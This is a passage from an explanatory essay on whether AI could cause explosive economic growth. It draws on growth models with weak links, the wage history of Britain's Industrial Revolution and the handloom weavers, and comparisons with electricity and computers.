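- Governments could restrict AI. Erdil and Besiroglu take this seriously, but they think it would require lasting cooperation between countries that all have strong reasons to defect.
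- Land, energy or other inputs could run short. They reply that people who make this argument rarely calculate how much growth those inputs would allow.
- People may prefer goods and services from other people. They think this underestimates AI that can do human work flexibly.
- The remaining objections include slow automation and the difficulty of making AI systems do what people want.

They still warn against high confidence, since any forecast of explosive growth applies economic models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

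### How fast could machines copy themselves?

Growth could also explode without new ideas if machines could build more machines quickly enough. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically this way, while automating research alone might not.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the speed with a model in which technology stands still. Each year the economy saves a share s of its output and spends it on AI workers and ordinary capital. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

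cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

The cost estimate is based on a common guess that the human brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second. In 2023, hardware with that capacity cost about $15,000. At that price, the economy has to save about 20% of its output, which Western countries have done in the past and several East Asian countries have far exceeded. Delays of a few years between investing and getting the new workers reduce growth only slightly. If AI workers became ten times cheaper, growth would be about five times as fast.

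The result depends on how much equipment each AI worker needs. Growth in this model is fastest when 70% of investment goes to AI workers, which leaves each $15,000 AI worker with about $6,400 of other capital. American workers today have about $424,000 each, based on Erdil and Besiroglu's figures. An AI programmer might manage with very little equipment, but a robot that mines copper or builds houses probably couldn't.

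Suppose instead that AI workers needed as much equipment as people do. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts the capital stock at about 2.5 years of output, with 5% of it wearing out each year. An economy that saved 20% of its output would then grow by only about 3% a year, however cheap its AI workers were. If it saved everything and people consumed nothing, it would grow by about 35%. Better technology would raise both figures, and AI workers could use the same machines day and night. The plausible growth rate for self-copying factories still ranges from roughly today's rate to well above the explosive threshold.

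### Weak links

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, drop the assumption that plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another. In their model, every product requires many tasks, and either people or machines can do each one. A firm automates a task when a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. Output is

Y = (sum of Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the amount of task i that the economy performs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another.

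If σ is below 1, every task is essential. With two tasks and a σ of one half, the formula simplifies to Y = 1 ÷ (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If the economy performs 2 units of each task, output is 1. If AI performs an infinite amount of the first task, output rises only to 2, because the second task is a weak link. If σ were 1 or more, an infinite amount of either task would make output infinite.

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Most studies of how easily firms swap capital for labour find values between 0.3 and 0.7, which are upper limits for σ in their model. Spending on computers also supports a value below 1. Computing has become vastly cheaper and more plentiful, but the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. If computers could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on them. In *A.I. and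 Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) suggests one reason they can't, which is that computers can invert matrices (a routine step in scientific calculation) very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

The model shows how much the economy gains when some tasks become free. If those tasks account for a share s of income, and the amount of every other task stays the same, output rises by a factor of

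(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

When σ is one half, the exponent is 1 and the factor is simply 1/(1−s). Free software, which is about 2% of the American economy, would then raise output by about 2%, and making 90% of the economy free would raise output tenfold. Other values of σ give very different answers:

| Share of the economy that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
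| One third | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1 million times |

The second row shows Jones and Tonetti's estimate for cognitive work, which they count as half of labour income and so a third of the economy. In a later article, Jones assumes that cognitive work is half of all inputs and still finds a gain of only 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). The formula gives that figure when σ is 0.2.

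These gains are small partly because the formula assumes that nobody changes jobs. If the people and machines that used to do the free tasks moved to the remaining ones and did them equally well, output would rise by a further factor of 1/(1−s). With σ at 0.3, free cognitive work would then raise output by about 78% instead of 19%, and making 90% of the economy free would raise it about 27-fold instead of 2.7-fold. Office workers wouldn't all make good electricians or nurses, so the real gain would probably lie in between, but it would still be finite because people would still have to do the remaining tasks.

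### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti used the model to work out how much past growth came from automation. They measured productivity growth, the part of output growth that doesn't come from adding workers and machines, which averaged 1.2% a year in American business between 1950 and 2023. Automating a task adds nothing at first, because firms switch when the machine and the person cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks.

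They then imagined a history in which machines improved just as fast but never took over any task that people still did in 1950. In that history, about 87% of later productivity growth disappears. The tasks that machines already did become so cheap that they account for almost none of the economy's costs, so making them even cheaper adds little to growth. Productivity in all the other tasks rises only as fast as people improve. On this view, growth depends on machines spreading to new tasks.

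The estimate relies on ChatGPT's judgments because no official statistics record which tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti asked it to list essential tasks in each industry and to judge how far firms had automated them by different dates. For American business overall, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the guaranteed gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the freeze might cost very little growth. The loss also depends on σ. It falls to 57% with a σ of 0.1 and rises to 134% with a σ of 0.5, which means that productivity would have fallen. In Jones and Tonetti's draft of January 2026, the freeze removed essentially all productivity growth. The general finding that automation drove much of past growth seems more secure than the figure of 87%.

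### Two simulations

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti added the ideas feedback to their model. Research also consists of tasks, and automating them produces more ideas, which improve machines and lead to further automation. They then ran two versions of the model.

In the version that continues past trends, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075, and income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. Jones's slides from May 2026 show slightly faster growth, rising through 2.3% and 2.6% to 3.0%.

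In the other version, machines in every industry improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people do. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports that a later draft has growth reaching 13% by 2040.

In both versions, growth explodes if machines can eventually do every task. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the version that continues past trends, the two paths are almost identical for 75 years, so growth figures from the next few decades couldn't show which path the economy was on.

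They also considered an intermediate case, in which the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Here a single number, which they call Φ, plays the same role as λ/φ + β in Erdil and Besiroglu's model. It is roughly

Φ = (0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate) ÷ 3%

The automation rate is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and the 1.43 is 1/(1−σ). If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. The historical automation rate of about 1.7% a year gives a Φ of about 0.95, and the computer industry's rate of about 4% gives about 2. Even at the lower value, growth eventually reaches 19% a year, but only after a very long time.

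The threshold is an automation rate of about 1.75%, almost exactly the historical rate, so a small error in ChatGPT's judgements could put the economy on either side of it. Below the threshold, lowering Φ from 0.95 to 0.90 would cut long-run growth from 19% to 9%. These differences matter much more for the distant future than for the next few decades, when growth stays slow either way at the historical rate of automation.

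### Automating AI research

If automation spread much faster than it has in the past, AI research would be the most likely cause. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that develop them and are on track to automate most AI R&D within a few years.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which advances in one field make research in others more productive. Better software, for example, helps engineers design better chips, which run more AI researchers. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5% of research tasks in other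 fields makes modeled output infinite within six years. Weak links don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough.

*Once AI Research Is Automated Will AI Progress Accelerate*, an earlier article from the research organisation Forethought, estimated the chance that each loop would sustain accelerating AI progress without the others at about 50% for AI that improves its own software, 65% for AI that designs better chips, and 80% for AI that manufactures more chips. These estimates are judgements backed by qualitative arguments, and they concern progress in AI rather than growth in the whole economy.

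Weak links also exist within research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) works out the most research an economy could do if computing power were unlimited but AI could do only a share α of research tasks:

maximum research = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

L is the amount of research humans could do without AI. If σ is 0.3 and AI can do 90% of the tasks, research can rise to at most 27 times that level. If AI can do 99%, the limit is about 720 times. More computing power can't raise the limit, so AI has to become capable of doing more tasks. It also has to become more efficient, so that more copies can run on the same chips, because research needs an ever larger workforce as ideas become harder to find. Without progress in both capability and efficiency, the acceleration stalls.

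The six-year result therefore depends mainly on the assumption that humans have no tasks left in software research. Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, proposes measuring this field by field. He argues that AI's effect on research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the remaining bottlenecks are. A field in which AI does 99% of the work could still progress much more slowly than one in which it does everything.

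### How soon will the human tasks run out?

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists and AI researchers to their views on weak links. The assumed pace of automation also accounts for much of it. By Jones and Tonetti's count, people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. At a constant automation rate of 2% a year, that share would take nearly 150 years to fall to 1%, compared with over 70 years at 4% and about seven at 40%.

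Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak in 2026, expects something close to the last of these. He forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he thinks general-purpose robots will match a typical human worker by about 2030. He argues that the value of σ will then hardly matter, because human labour will no longer be the weak link. He points out that Jones and Tonetti's data on automation end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effects of AI that can learn many kinds of task. He also cites measurements by the research group METR, which show AI completing steadily longer tasks.

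Most of this evidence concerns work on computers, but he extends it to physical work. He argues that robots' software can now learn about as well as people do, and that the remaining work is mostly ordinary hardware engineering. If he is wrong about the hardware, Jones and Tonetti's slower path becomes more plausible, even if AI soon does all office work.

Bayesian Investor also disagrees with Jones about which human tasks would hold the economy back. Jones's examples include calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor thinks machines will soon outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. He accepts that some tasks, such as dementia care or professional sport, might resist automation, but says a company building factories and rockets doesn't need them.

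Jones and Tonetti's model rules this out because it has a single product that requires every task. In a real economy, an industry that needed no human work could keep expanding while kindergartens stayed the same size. How much this raised measured growth would depend on how people used their income. If they spent a growing share of it on human services, the automated industries would become a small part of the economy, much as computers have. If the owners of automated industries put most of their income back into more machines, those industries could dominate the economy instead.

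Some inputs would still be scarce once machines did all the work, and Bayesian Investor expects energy to be one of them. In Erdil and Besiroglu's equations, such inputs can account for up to about a third of production without preventing an explosion. That limit assumes their share stays the same as everything else becomes plentiful. If these inputs are weak links too, their share of income would rise as other inputs became cheap, and growth could slow even if that share started well below a third.

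## Would AI repeat the Industrial Revolution?

Britain between about 1760 and 1860 has one of the fullest early records of machines taking over human work. Economic growth rose slowly, and for several decades most workers gained little. Handloom weaving, one of the country's larger trades, first prospered because of machines and then collapsed. Wages eventually grew as fast as output, partly because machines needed people to run them and partly because new kinds of work appeared. AGI would need few operators and could do the new work too, so a forecaster can't assume wages would recover as they did in Britain.

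### How slowly growth rose

Robin Hanson treats industry as a new growth mode, but inside Britain the change took most of a century. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, used new annual estimates of British output to calculate average growth rates:

| Period | Total output | Output per worker | What a worker's wage could buy |
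|---|---|---|---|
| 1770–1800 | 1.2% | 0.43% | 0.30% |
| 1800–1830 | 1.6% | 0.31% | 0.15% |
| 1830–1860 | 2.3% | 0.92% | 1.01% |

Before 1830, most of the growth in output came from a larger workforce. Output per worker was growing so slowly that it would have taken more than 150 years to double.

Growth was slow because most of the economy, including farming and most services, had changed little. Textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4% of workers even in 1851. Steam also took decades to raise productivity much. James Watt patented his engine in 1769, but Crafts estimates that steam added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830. It added 0.41 points a year between 1850 and 1870, as more efficient high-pressure engines spread.

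Cotton was the main exception. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. It took 2,000 hours on the machines of 1780 and 300 on those of 1795, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). The cotton industry grew from about 1% of British output in the early 1780s to 7–8% by 1811–13. But even cutting the labor needed for one task by more than 99% did little for the whole economy, as models with weak links would predict.

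### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels wrote in the 1840s that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. The economic historian Robert Allen (2009) named the period after him in *Engels' pause*. Allen found that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. He also found that labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late 18th century to about half by the middle of the 19th, while the rate of profit doubled.

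Other historians think workers did better. The two sides mostly agree on how much money workers earned but disagree about prices. Gregory Clark's price index produces much faster real wage growth, but its first version gave bread and flour only 18.5% of a working family's budget, compared with about 30% in rival indices. Clark had relied partly on a political pamphlet from 1734, which he later dropped. Allen still rejects some of Clark's food prices, as do Acemoglu and Johnson.

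Historians usually estimate a labourer's annual income by multiplying a day's pay by 250, although nobody knows how many days people worked. *Unreal wages* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2018) avoids this assumption by using 6,800 payments to men hired by the year, and finds that incomes rose throughout industrialisation. Comparing annual pay with daily pay also suggests that the working year grew from under 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300, so some of the rise in income came from working more days. If a man's income rose by 35% while his working year grew from 250 days to 300, his pay per day rose by only 12.5%.

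The estimates for 1780 to 1840 differ widely:

| Wage series | Rise in real wages |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Allen's price index | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

Crafts puts the growth of output per worker over the same years at about 38%, so wages kept up only in Clark's series. In *Pessimism Perpetuated*, Charles Feinstein also adjusted earnings for unemployment, family size and the costs of city life. He concluded that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s.

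Crafts accepts that living standards rose slowly, but he disputes that income shifted from workers to owners. If a mill pays the same money wage while the price of cloth halves and the price of bread stays the same, its workers can buy only as much bread as before, but their wages are worth twice as much cloth. Similarly, British exports such as cotton became cheaper much faster than food did, so Crafts calculates labour's share by adjusting wages for the prices of what Britain produced. In his figures the share rises from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, whereas in Allen's it falls to 44.4%. Profits still grew from 17% of income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but mainly at the expense of landlords, whose share fell from 22% to 8.5%.

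Crafts concludes that the Industrial Revolution is not a precedent for technology rapidly taking income from workers. His argument weakens the case for a collapse in labour's share of income more than the case for a pause in wage growth, since by his own figures the average worker's real wage rose only about 12% between 1770 and 1820.

### The handloom weavers

Weavers at first did far better than the average, then far worse. Cheap machine-spun yarn created a huge demand for weavers. Weaving was easy to learn and people could do it at home, so thousands took it up, including many spinners whom the machines had put out of work. Crafts cites figures showing that a handloom weaver's weekly pay rose from 75 old pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805 (there were 240 to the pound).

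By the mid-1820s, the power loom was up to seven and a half times as fast as a handloom, and one boy could mind two power looms. Weekly pay for handloom weavers fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830, while factory workers' pay stayed at about 120. One parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

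Acemoglu and Johnson's figures show how the two technologies overlapped:

| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Factory weaving workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | few | few |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 11,000 |
| 1833 | 213,000 | at least 100,000 | 75,000 |

Power looms can't have caused the whole collapse in handloom weavers' pay, because pay was already falling when Britain had only a couple of thousand of them. The number of handloom weavers rose by 30% between 1806 and 1820, so crowding probably caused part of the fall. For AI, this suggests that pay in a trade can collapse when its workforce grows quickly, even before a much better machine takes over.

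Many handloom weavers stayed in the trade even as their pay fell. Some refused to give up their independence for factory discipline, but there was also little other work in Lancashire, where most of them lived. Spinning was already mechanised, and the factories didn't expand enough to absorb the weavers until later. Coal miners in Lancashire earned about the same in 1822 as in 1800. About 40,000 handloom weavers remained in 1850, and 3,000 in 1862.

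### Ricardo changes his mind

The economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later, he withdrew that opinion in a new chapter of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* and gave an example to show why.

A capitalist has £20,000. He has put £7,000 into buildings and tools, and uses the other £13,000 to pay workers for a year. They produce goods worth £15,000, which leaves him a profit of £2,000. One year he has half of them build a machine worth £7,500, while the others produce £7,500 of goods. He is as rich as before and still takes his £2,000, but only £5,500 remains to pay workers the following year, so his demand for labour falls by 58%. If the machine and the remaining workers earn him the same profit, it doesn't matter to him that the total value of his goods has halved.

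Ricardo thought a farmer could also replace workers with horses, by giving the horses the food that had supported 50 of his 100 men. The horse is a closer comparison to AI than the loom is, because it is a kind of worker and the farmer compares the cost of keeping it with the cost of employing a man.

Ricardo still opposed discouraging machinery. He expected cheaper goods to let owners save more and hire more workers with their savings until demand for labour recovered. He also thought capital kept in the country would always employ someone, since "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men", while capital sent abroad would employ nobody at home. But in a letter that year, which Acemoglu and Johnson quote, he wrote that if machinery could do all the work, "there would be no demand for labor".

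Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers changed Ricardo's mind. He entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on a committee that heard evidence about poverty. That August, cavalry charged a crowd of about 60,000 in Manchester who were calling for political reform, many of them angry about weavers' pay. This evidence is circumstantial, and Acemoglu and Johnson admit that nobody has found the moment he changed his mind, but Ricardo's example doesn't depend on why he did.

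They explain the weavers' fate by distinguishing average from marginal productivity. Suppose ten handloom weavers make 100 pieces of cloth a week, and an eleventh would add ten more. If new looms let two weavers make 200 pieces, average output per worker rises from 10 to 100. But once those two are running all the looms, a third weaver adds almost nothing, so the employer has little reason to raise pay to attract one. Automation can therefore raise average output per worker while reducing what an additional worker adds.

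On this view, workers are likely to share in the gains when technology creates new tasks for people and workers have enough power to bargain for a share. Early factory workers had very little of either. Fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832, and the law stopped workers from bargaining together, while mill owners agreed among themselves not to hire anyone who had quit another mill. Acemoglu and Johnson also draw on the historian E. P. Thompson, who stressed that weavers lost control over their working day as well as their income.

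They apply the same two conditions to AI. They expect results as bad as those Ricardo saw, or worse, if companies use it mainly to replace and monitor workers. If companies use it to help people do more, the gains could be widely shared. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers* gives an example from the economist David Autor, in which health workers with no experience of lung ultrasound took high-quality scans with the help of an AI tool. Such examples fit today's AI better than AGI, which could interpret the scan and decide on the treatment itself.

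### What ended the pause

Allen thinks capital accumulation ended the pause. In his model, firms needed machines and people in nearly fixed proportions, and growing cities needed houses and streets for their new workers. When technology improved after 1800, capital became scarce and profits rose. Capitalists saved almost 20% of their profits and landlords about 14% of their rents, while workers saved nothing. Investment grew from about 6% of output in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. By mid-century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and wages began to rise with output. Ricardo expected roughly this kind of recovery through saving.

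Allen's model reproduces the timing of the turn in wages, which he didn't build into it. But he set labour's share of income at 68% in 1770 and 58% in 1860, and Crafts disputes that the share fell at all.

Population growth may explain much of the pause. When Allen reran the model without population growth, the pause disappeared. *When Did Growth Begin* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) also attributes stagnant wages to rapid population growth. Crafts estimates that population growth this fast would have cut real wages by about 25% in earlier centuries, so even a small rise looks like a good result. But population grew just as quickly after 1860, and wages rose anyway because investment had caught up.

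New tasks also raised the demand for labour. Railways and heavy industry needed designers, mechanics and clerks, and American methods of making standard parts created technical jobs for people who had not trained in a craft. Acemoglu and Johnson think such work became widespread only after about 1850. Crafts dates the change earlier, citing figures in which the lower-middle-class share of families rose from 8.6% in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846.

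Schooling probably didn't start the rise in wages. Allen found little growth in schooling or literacy before 1860, and skilled workers' pay didn't rise relative to other workers', as it would have if employers had been competing for skilled workers.

Unions and the wider vote also came too late to explain why wages started rising. Real wages began rising steadily in the 1830s, whereas Acemoglu and Johnson date the growing influence of unions and the wider vote to the decades after about 1850. Parliament did make smaller changes earlier. It gave industrial cities seats in 1832, sent inspectors into factories to enforce limits on child labour from 1833, and in the 1840s repealed the Corn Laws, which had kept food expensive. Unions and the vote more likely helped workers keep a share of later growth and improved their hours and conditions.

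### Machines that need no operators

The five tests for copyable workers show where the comparison breaks down:

| Question | Britain, 1760–1860 | Copyable AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| How fast can the supply of workers grow? | About 1% a year | Capacity to run AI agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year |
| What does a worker cost to keep? | Food and housing for a family | Hardware and energy |
| Who receives the income? | Workers received about 45–65% | The AI's owner, or customers if competition lowers prices |
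| Do more workers produce more ideas? | Yes, but machines invented nothing | Yes, if AI can do research |
| What stays scarce? | People, once there was enough capital | Chips, energy and any work AI can't do |

Industrial machines could multiply quickly. The number of power looms grew about 16% a year between 1820 and 1833, doubling roughly every five years. But factory weaving needed about three workers for every four looms in both years, so sevenfold growth in looms meant nearly sevenfold growth in jobs. At first, the looms destroyed more jobs than they created. Cloth then became so cheap, and sales grew so much, that by 1862 cotton factories employed 452,000 people, more than the whole industry had in 1820, including hand weavers.

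AI workers would break this link between machines and jobs, because AGI could supervise its own copies. In Allen's model, more capital raised wages because each new machine needed people. AI workers would replace people, so owners who reinvested their profits in them wouldn't make human labour scarcer.

New tasks would no longer be reserved for people either. Kishtainy describes two opposing effects from the work of Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Machines displace workers from old tasks, and new tasks reinstate them, as when electricity created the job of telephone operator. If AI can learn a new task as soon as it appears, only displacement remains. In an interview with Knowable Magazine, the economist Anton Korinek calls this the main difference from past technology, since AGI could do any cognitive task.

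### How long could human work last?

Physical work could still need people for some time, as in Jones's examples of weak links. Kishtainy makes the same point and cites tests by the economist William Nordhaus, which found that most of the conditions for runaway growth were far from met. Nordhaus ran the tests before the current generation of AI, so they are weak evidence about timing.

Regulation could also protect jobs for a while. Licensing rules let nurse practitioners do work that once required a doctor, and similar rules could reserve tasks for people. A law requiring a human to sign every prescription would preserve some jobs however good AI became. Ricardo's warning would still apply, since companies could move the work to countries without such rules. Some customers will also want a person. Korinek suggests therapists, childcare providers and religious counsellors as examples, but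 he thinks societies may later need to pay everyone a basic income.

If these jobs survive, their pay could at first rise. When machines made yarn cheap, weaving, which machines couldn't yet do, became more valuable, and weavers prospered for about 20 years. Cheap AI could likewise raise pay for builders, electricians and carers. But office workers who lost their jobs would look for work in those trades, as spinners did in weaving, and robots could later replace workers there, as the power loom replaced handloom weavers.

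The online essay *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* puts the harmful phase of the Industrial Revolution at close to a century, counting disease and early death in the new cities. Its writer suspects that AI's harmful phase would be shorter, but offers 2-to-1 odds that people will look back on a harmful phase even if superintelligent AI has led to a good future by 2040. One commenter objects that industry didn't cause all of the harm, because crowded cities had been deadly since Roman times and child labour was already normal.

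Faster growth could shorten a pause in wages. By Allen's figures, output per worker grew 46% over the 60 years of Engels' pause. That growth would take 19 years at 2% a year and less than 18 months at 30% a year. But people wouldn't retrain, move house or change the law any faster. Handloom weaving took about 30 years after 1820 to shrink to a small trade, long enough for many weavers' children to find other work. If AI took over a trade in three years, nearly all the losses would fall on the people already in it.

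## Is AI like electricity and the computer?

Steam power eventually raised Britain's growth rate, but electricity, the petrol engine and the computer didn't raise that of the United States. They changed how nearly everyone there worked and lived, while income per person kept growing at about 2% a year. Most economists who forecast the effects of AI start from these later technologies, so they expect large changes spread over decades and a growth rate close to today's. The comparison fits AI that takes over some tasks and leaves the rest to people better than it fits AGI.

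### 150 years of steady growth

Electricity and the computer are general-purpose technologies, which spread to almost every industry, keep improving for decades and lead to further inventions. Electricity, for example, led to the lift, the refrigerator and the radio.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones describes two extreme scenarios. In one, AI makes growth explode. In the other, which he calls "business as usual", AI is the next general-purpose technology. His evidence for the second is that American income per person has stayed close to a trend of 2% annual growth for 150 years, rising nearly 20-fold. Income fell well below the trend during the Great Depression but returned to it within about a decade.

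Jones compares this line with the inventions of the same years. In the 1870s Thomas Edison was only starting to experiment with electric light, and 50 years later electricity had transformed factories and cities. Engines, aeroplanes, antibiotics, transistors, personal computers and the internet followed. As far as Jones can tell, none of them changed the long-run growth rate.

Jones's most striking example is the computer. A desktop machine today has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, which means computing power grew by more than 40% a year for half a century. Income per person nearly tripled over the same period. In a Stanford podcast that McDowell (2026) wrote up, Jones guessed that computers had perhaps doubled his own output as a researcher. He thinks the gain was limited by weak links, the parts of his work that a computer can't do.

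These technologies could have had large effects even though growth stayed steady. Jones suggests that improvements to any one technology become harder to find, so growth would have slowed if nothing had come after steam or electricity. On this view, each new technology kept growth at 2% for a few more decades, and AI may do the same. He calls this a hypothesis, and it is hard to test because nobody can observe an America without electricity. It also requires a lot of luck, because each technology had to arrive at the right time and have about the right effect to hold growth at the same rate for 150 years.

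Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, also described a theory that relies less on luck. Because ideas come from people, long-run growth depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. If that number grows steadily, income can too, regardless of what the researchers work on.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If each new invention sustains growth for a while, AI is one more such invention and would keep growth near 2%. If the number of researchers sets the pace, growth stayed at 2% because research needed people, whose numbers could rise only slowly. AI workers that can do research and be copied would remove that limit, so growth could speed up.

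### Computers' shrinking share of income

Jones also uses computers to question the forecast that AI's owners will end up with nearly all income. According to his 2025 talk, computers' share of American GDP rose from 2.5% to 3.1% during the 1990s and has since fallen to about 2%. His later figures are higher, but they also show a fall of about a third since 2000.

The share fell because prices dropped faster than purchases grew. If a firm buys twice as many computers while the price of each falls by 60%, it spends 20% less on computers. The money it saves goes to whatever is still scarce, as models with weak links would predict.

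AI's share of the economy could shrink as computers' share did, since the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling even faster. But while computers' share shrank, people were still paid to do the work that computers couldn't. If AI could do that work too, the money would go to the owners of other scarce things, such as land, energy or chips. Jones notes that labour's share of income has also slipped even as the computer share fell, while the share going to capital as a whole has risen a little.

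### Why adoption takes decades

A technology that eventually doubles output adds about 15 percentage points a year to growth if everyone adopts it within five years. Spread over 30 years, the same gain adds about 2.3 points a year, and over 50 years about 1.4. Slow adoption can therefore make a very large change hard to see in the growth figures.

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, with much variation, and that newer technologies spread faster than older ones. The average includes many poor countries, so it probably overstates the delay in rich ones. But it covers only the time until a country first uses a technology, and most firms adopt it later and take longer still to use it well.

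Jones estimates that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the American economy, partly because businesses had to reorganise. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods to get much from electricity. The economic historian Paul David called this change "long-delayed and far from automatic" (quoted in Rinehart 2026). Shops had to put barcodes on their goods and link their tills to their stock records before they could use computers to work out what to reorder.

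Other delays come from the investments and inventions a technology depends on. Cars needed paved roads and filling stations, and AI needs chips, data centres and power plants, which take years to build.

Safety rules and customers' caution slow adoption further, especially where mistakes can kill. Self-driving cars completed a desert race organised by the US Defense Department in 2005, and Jones points out that the technology is still spreading more than 20 years later. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* argues that earlier technologies took years or decades to affect economic data, so small effects so far don't show that AI's eventual effects will be small.

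### "AI as normal technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for putting AI in this class. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. They accept that it may transform the economy, but they reject the picture of AI as a separate species or a superintelligent being that acts on its own.

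Their argument is mainly about speed. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan divides the spread of a technology into four stages:

- **Invention** produces new methods, such as large language models.
- **Innovation** turns the methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in.
- **Early adoption** begins when individuals try the products, for example by making simple apps.
- **Adaptation** comes last, when people and organisations change how they work to suit the technology.

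Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in the laboratory needn't cause a sudden change in the economy.

One limit is the gap between what AI can do and what it does reliably. Suppose a job has ten steps and an AI system gets each one right 95% of the time. It will finish the job without a mistake only about 60% of the time, which is too low for most employers to leave it unsupervised. Narayanan argues that tests of AI models therefore don't show whether products built on them are useful. Organisations and laws also change slowly, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades.

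They also pointed to how little people used AI at work. About 40% of American adults had tried generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. oliviahelens quotes these figures in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay. The figures predate AI agents that can complete long tasks alone, so they are weak evidence about adoption now. In the longer term, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more and more of their working time directing and checking AI.

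Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies an important assumption in the argument, that each advance in AI must wait until the previous one is widely deployed. This might be true if AI can learn the untidy parts of a job only by doing the job. But a system that becomes extremely good at one kind of work, such as programming, may pick up general skills that help it learn other kinds with little practice. Developers may also learn enough from a few early customers. For example, a hospital chain that tests an AI doctor could provide the necessary experience long before most hospitals buy one. Slow adoption would then delay AI's economic effects without slowing the development of AI.

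The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer* objects to the word "normal". Its writer understands Narayanan to expect gradual progress over the next few decades towards AI that can replace people in much of what they do, and argues that, if so, "normal" is the wrong word. This matters for forecasting because a claim that AGI will arrive slowly is compatible with almost any view of wages and growth after it arrives.

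### What economists forecast

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, measured how much economists rely on this class. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 who work on policy), 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average.

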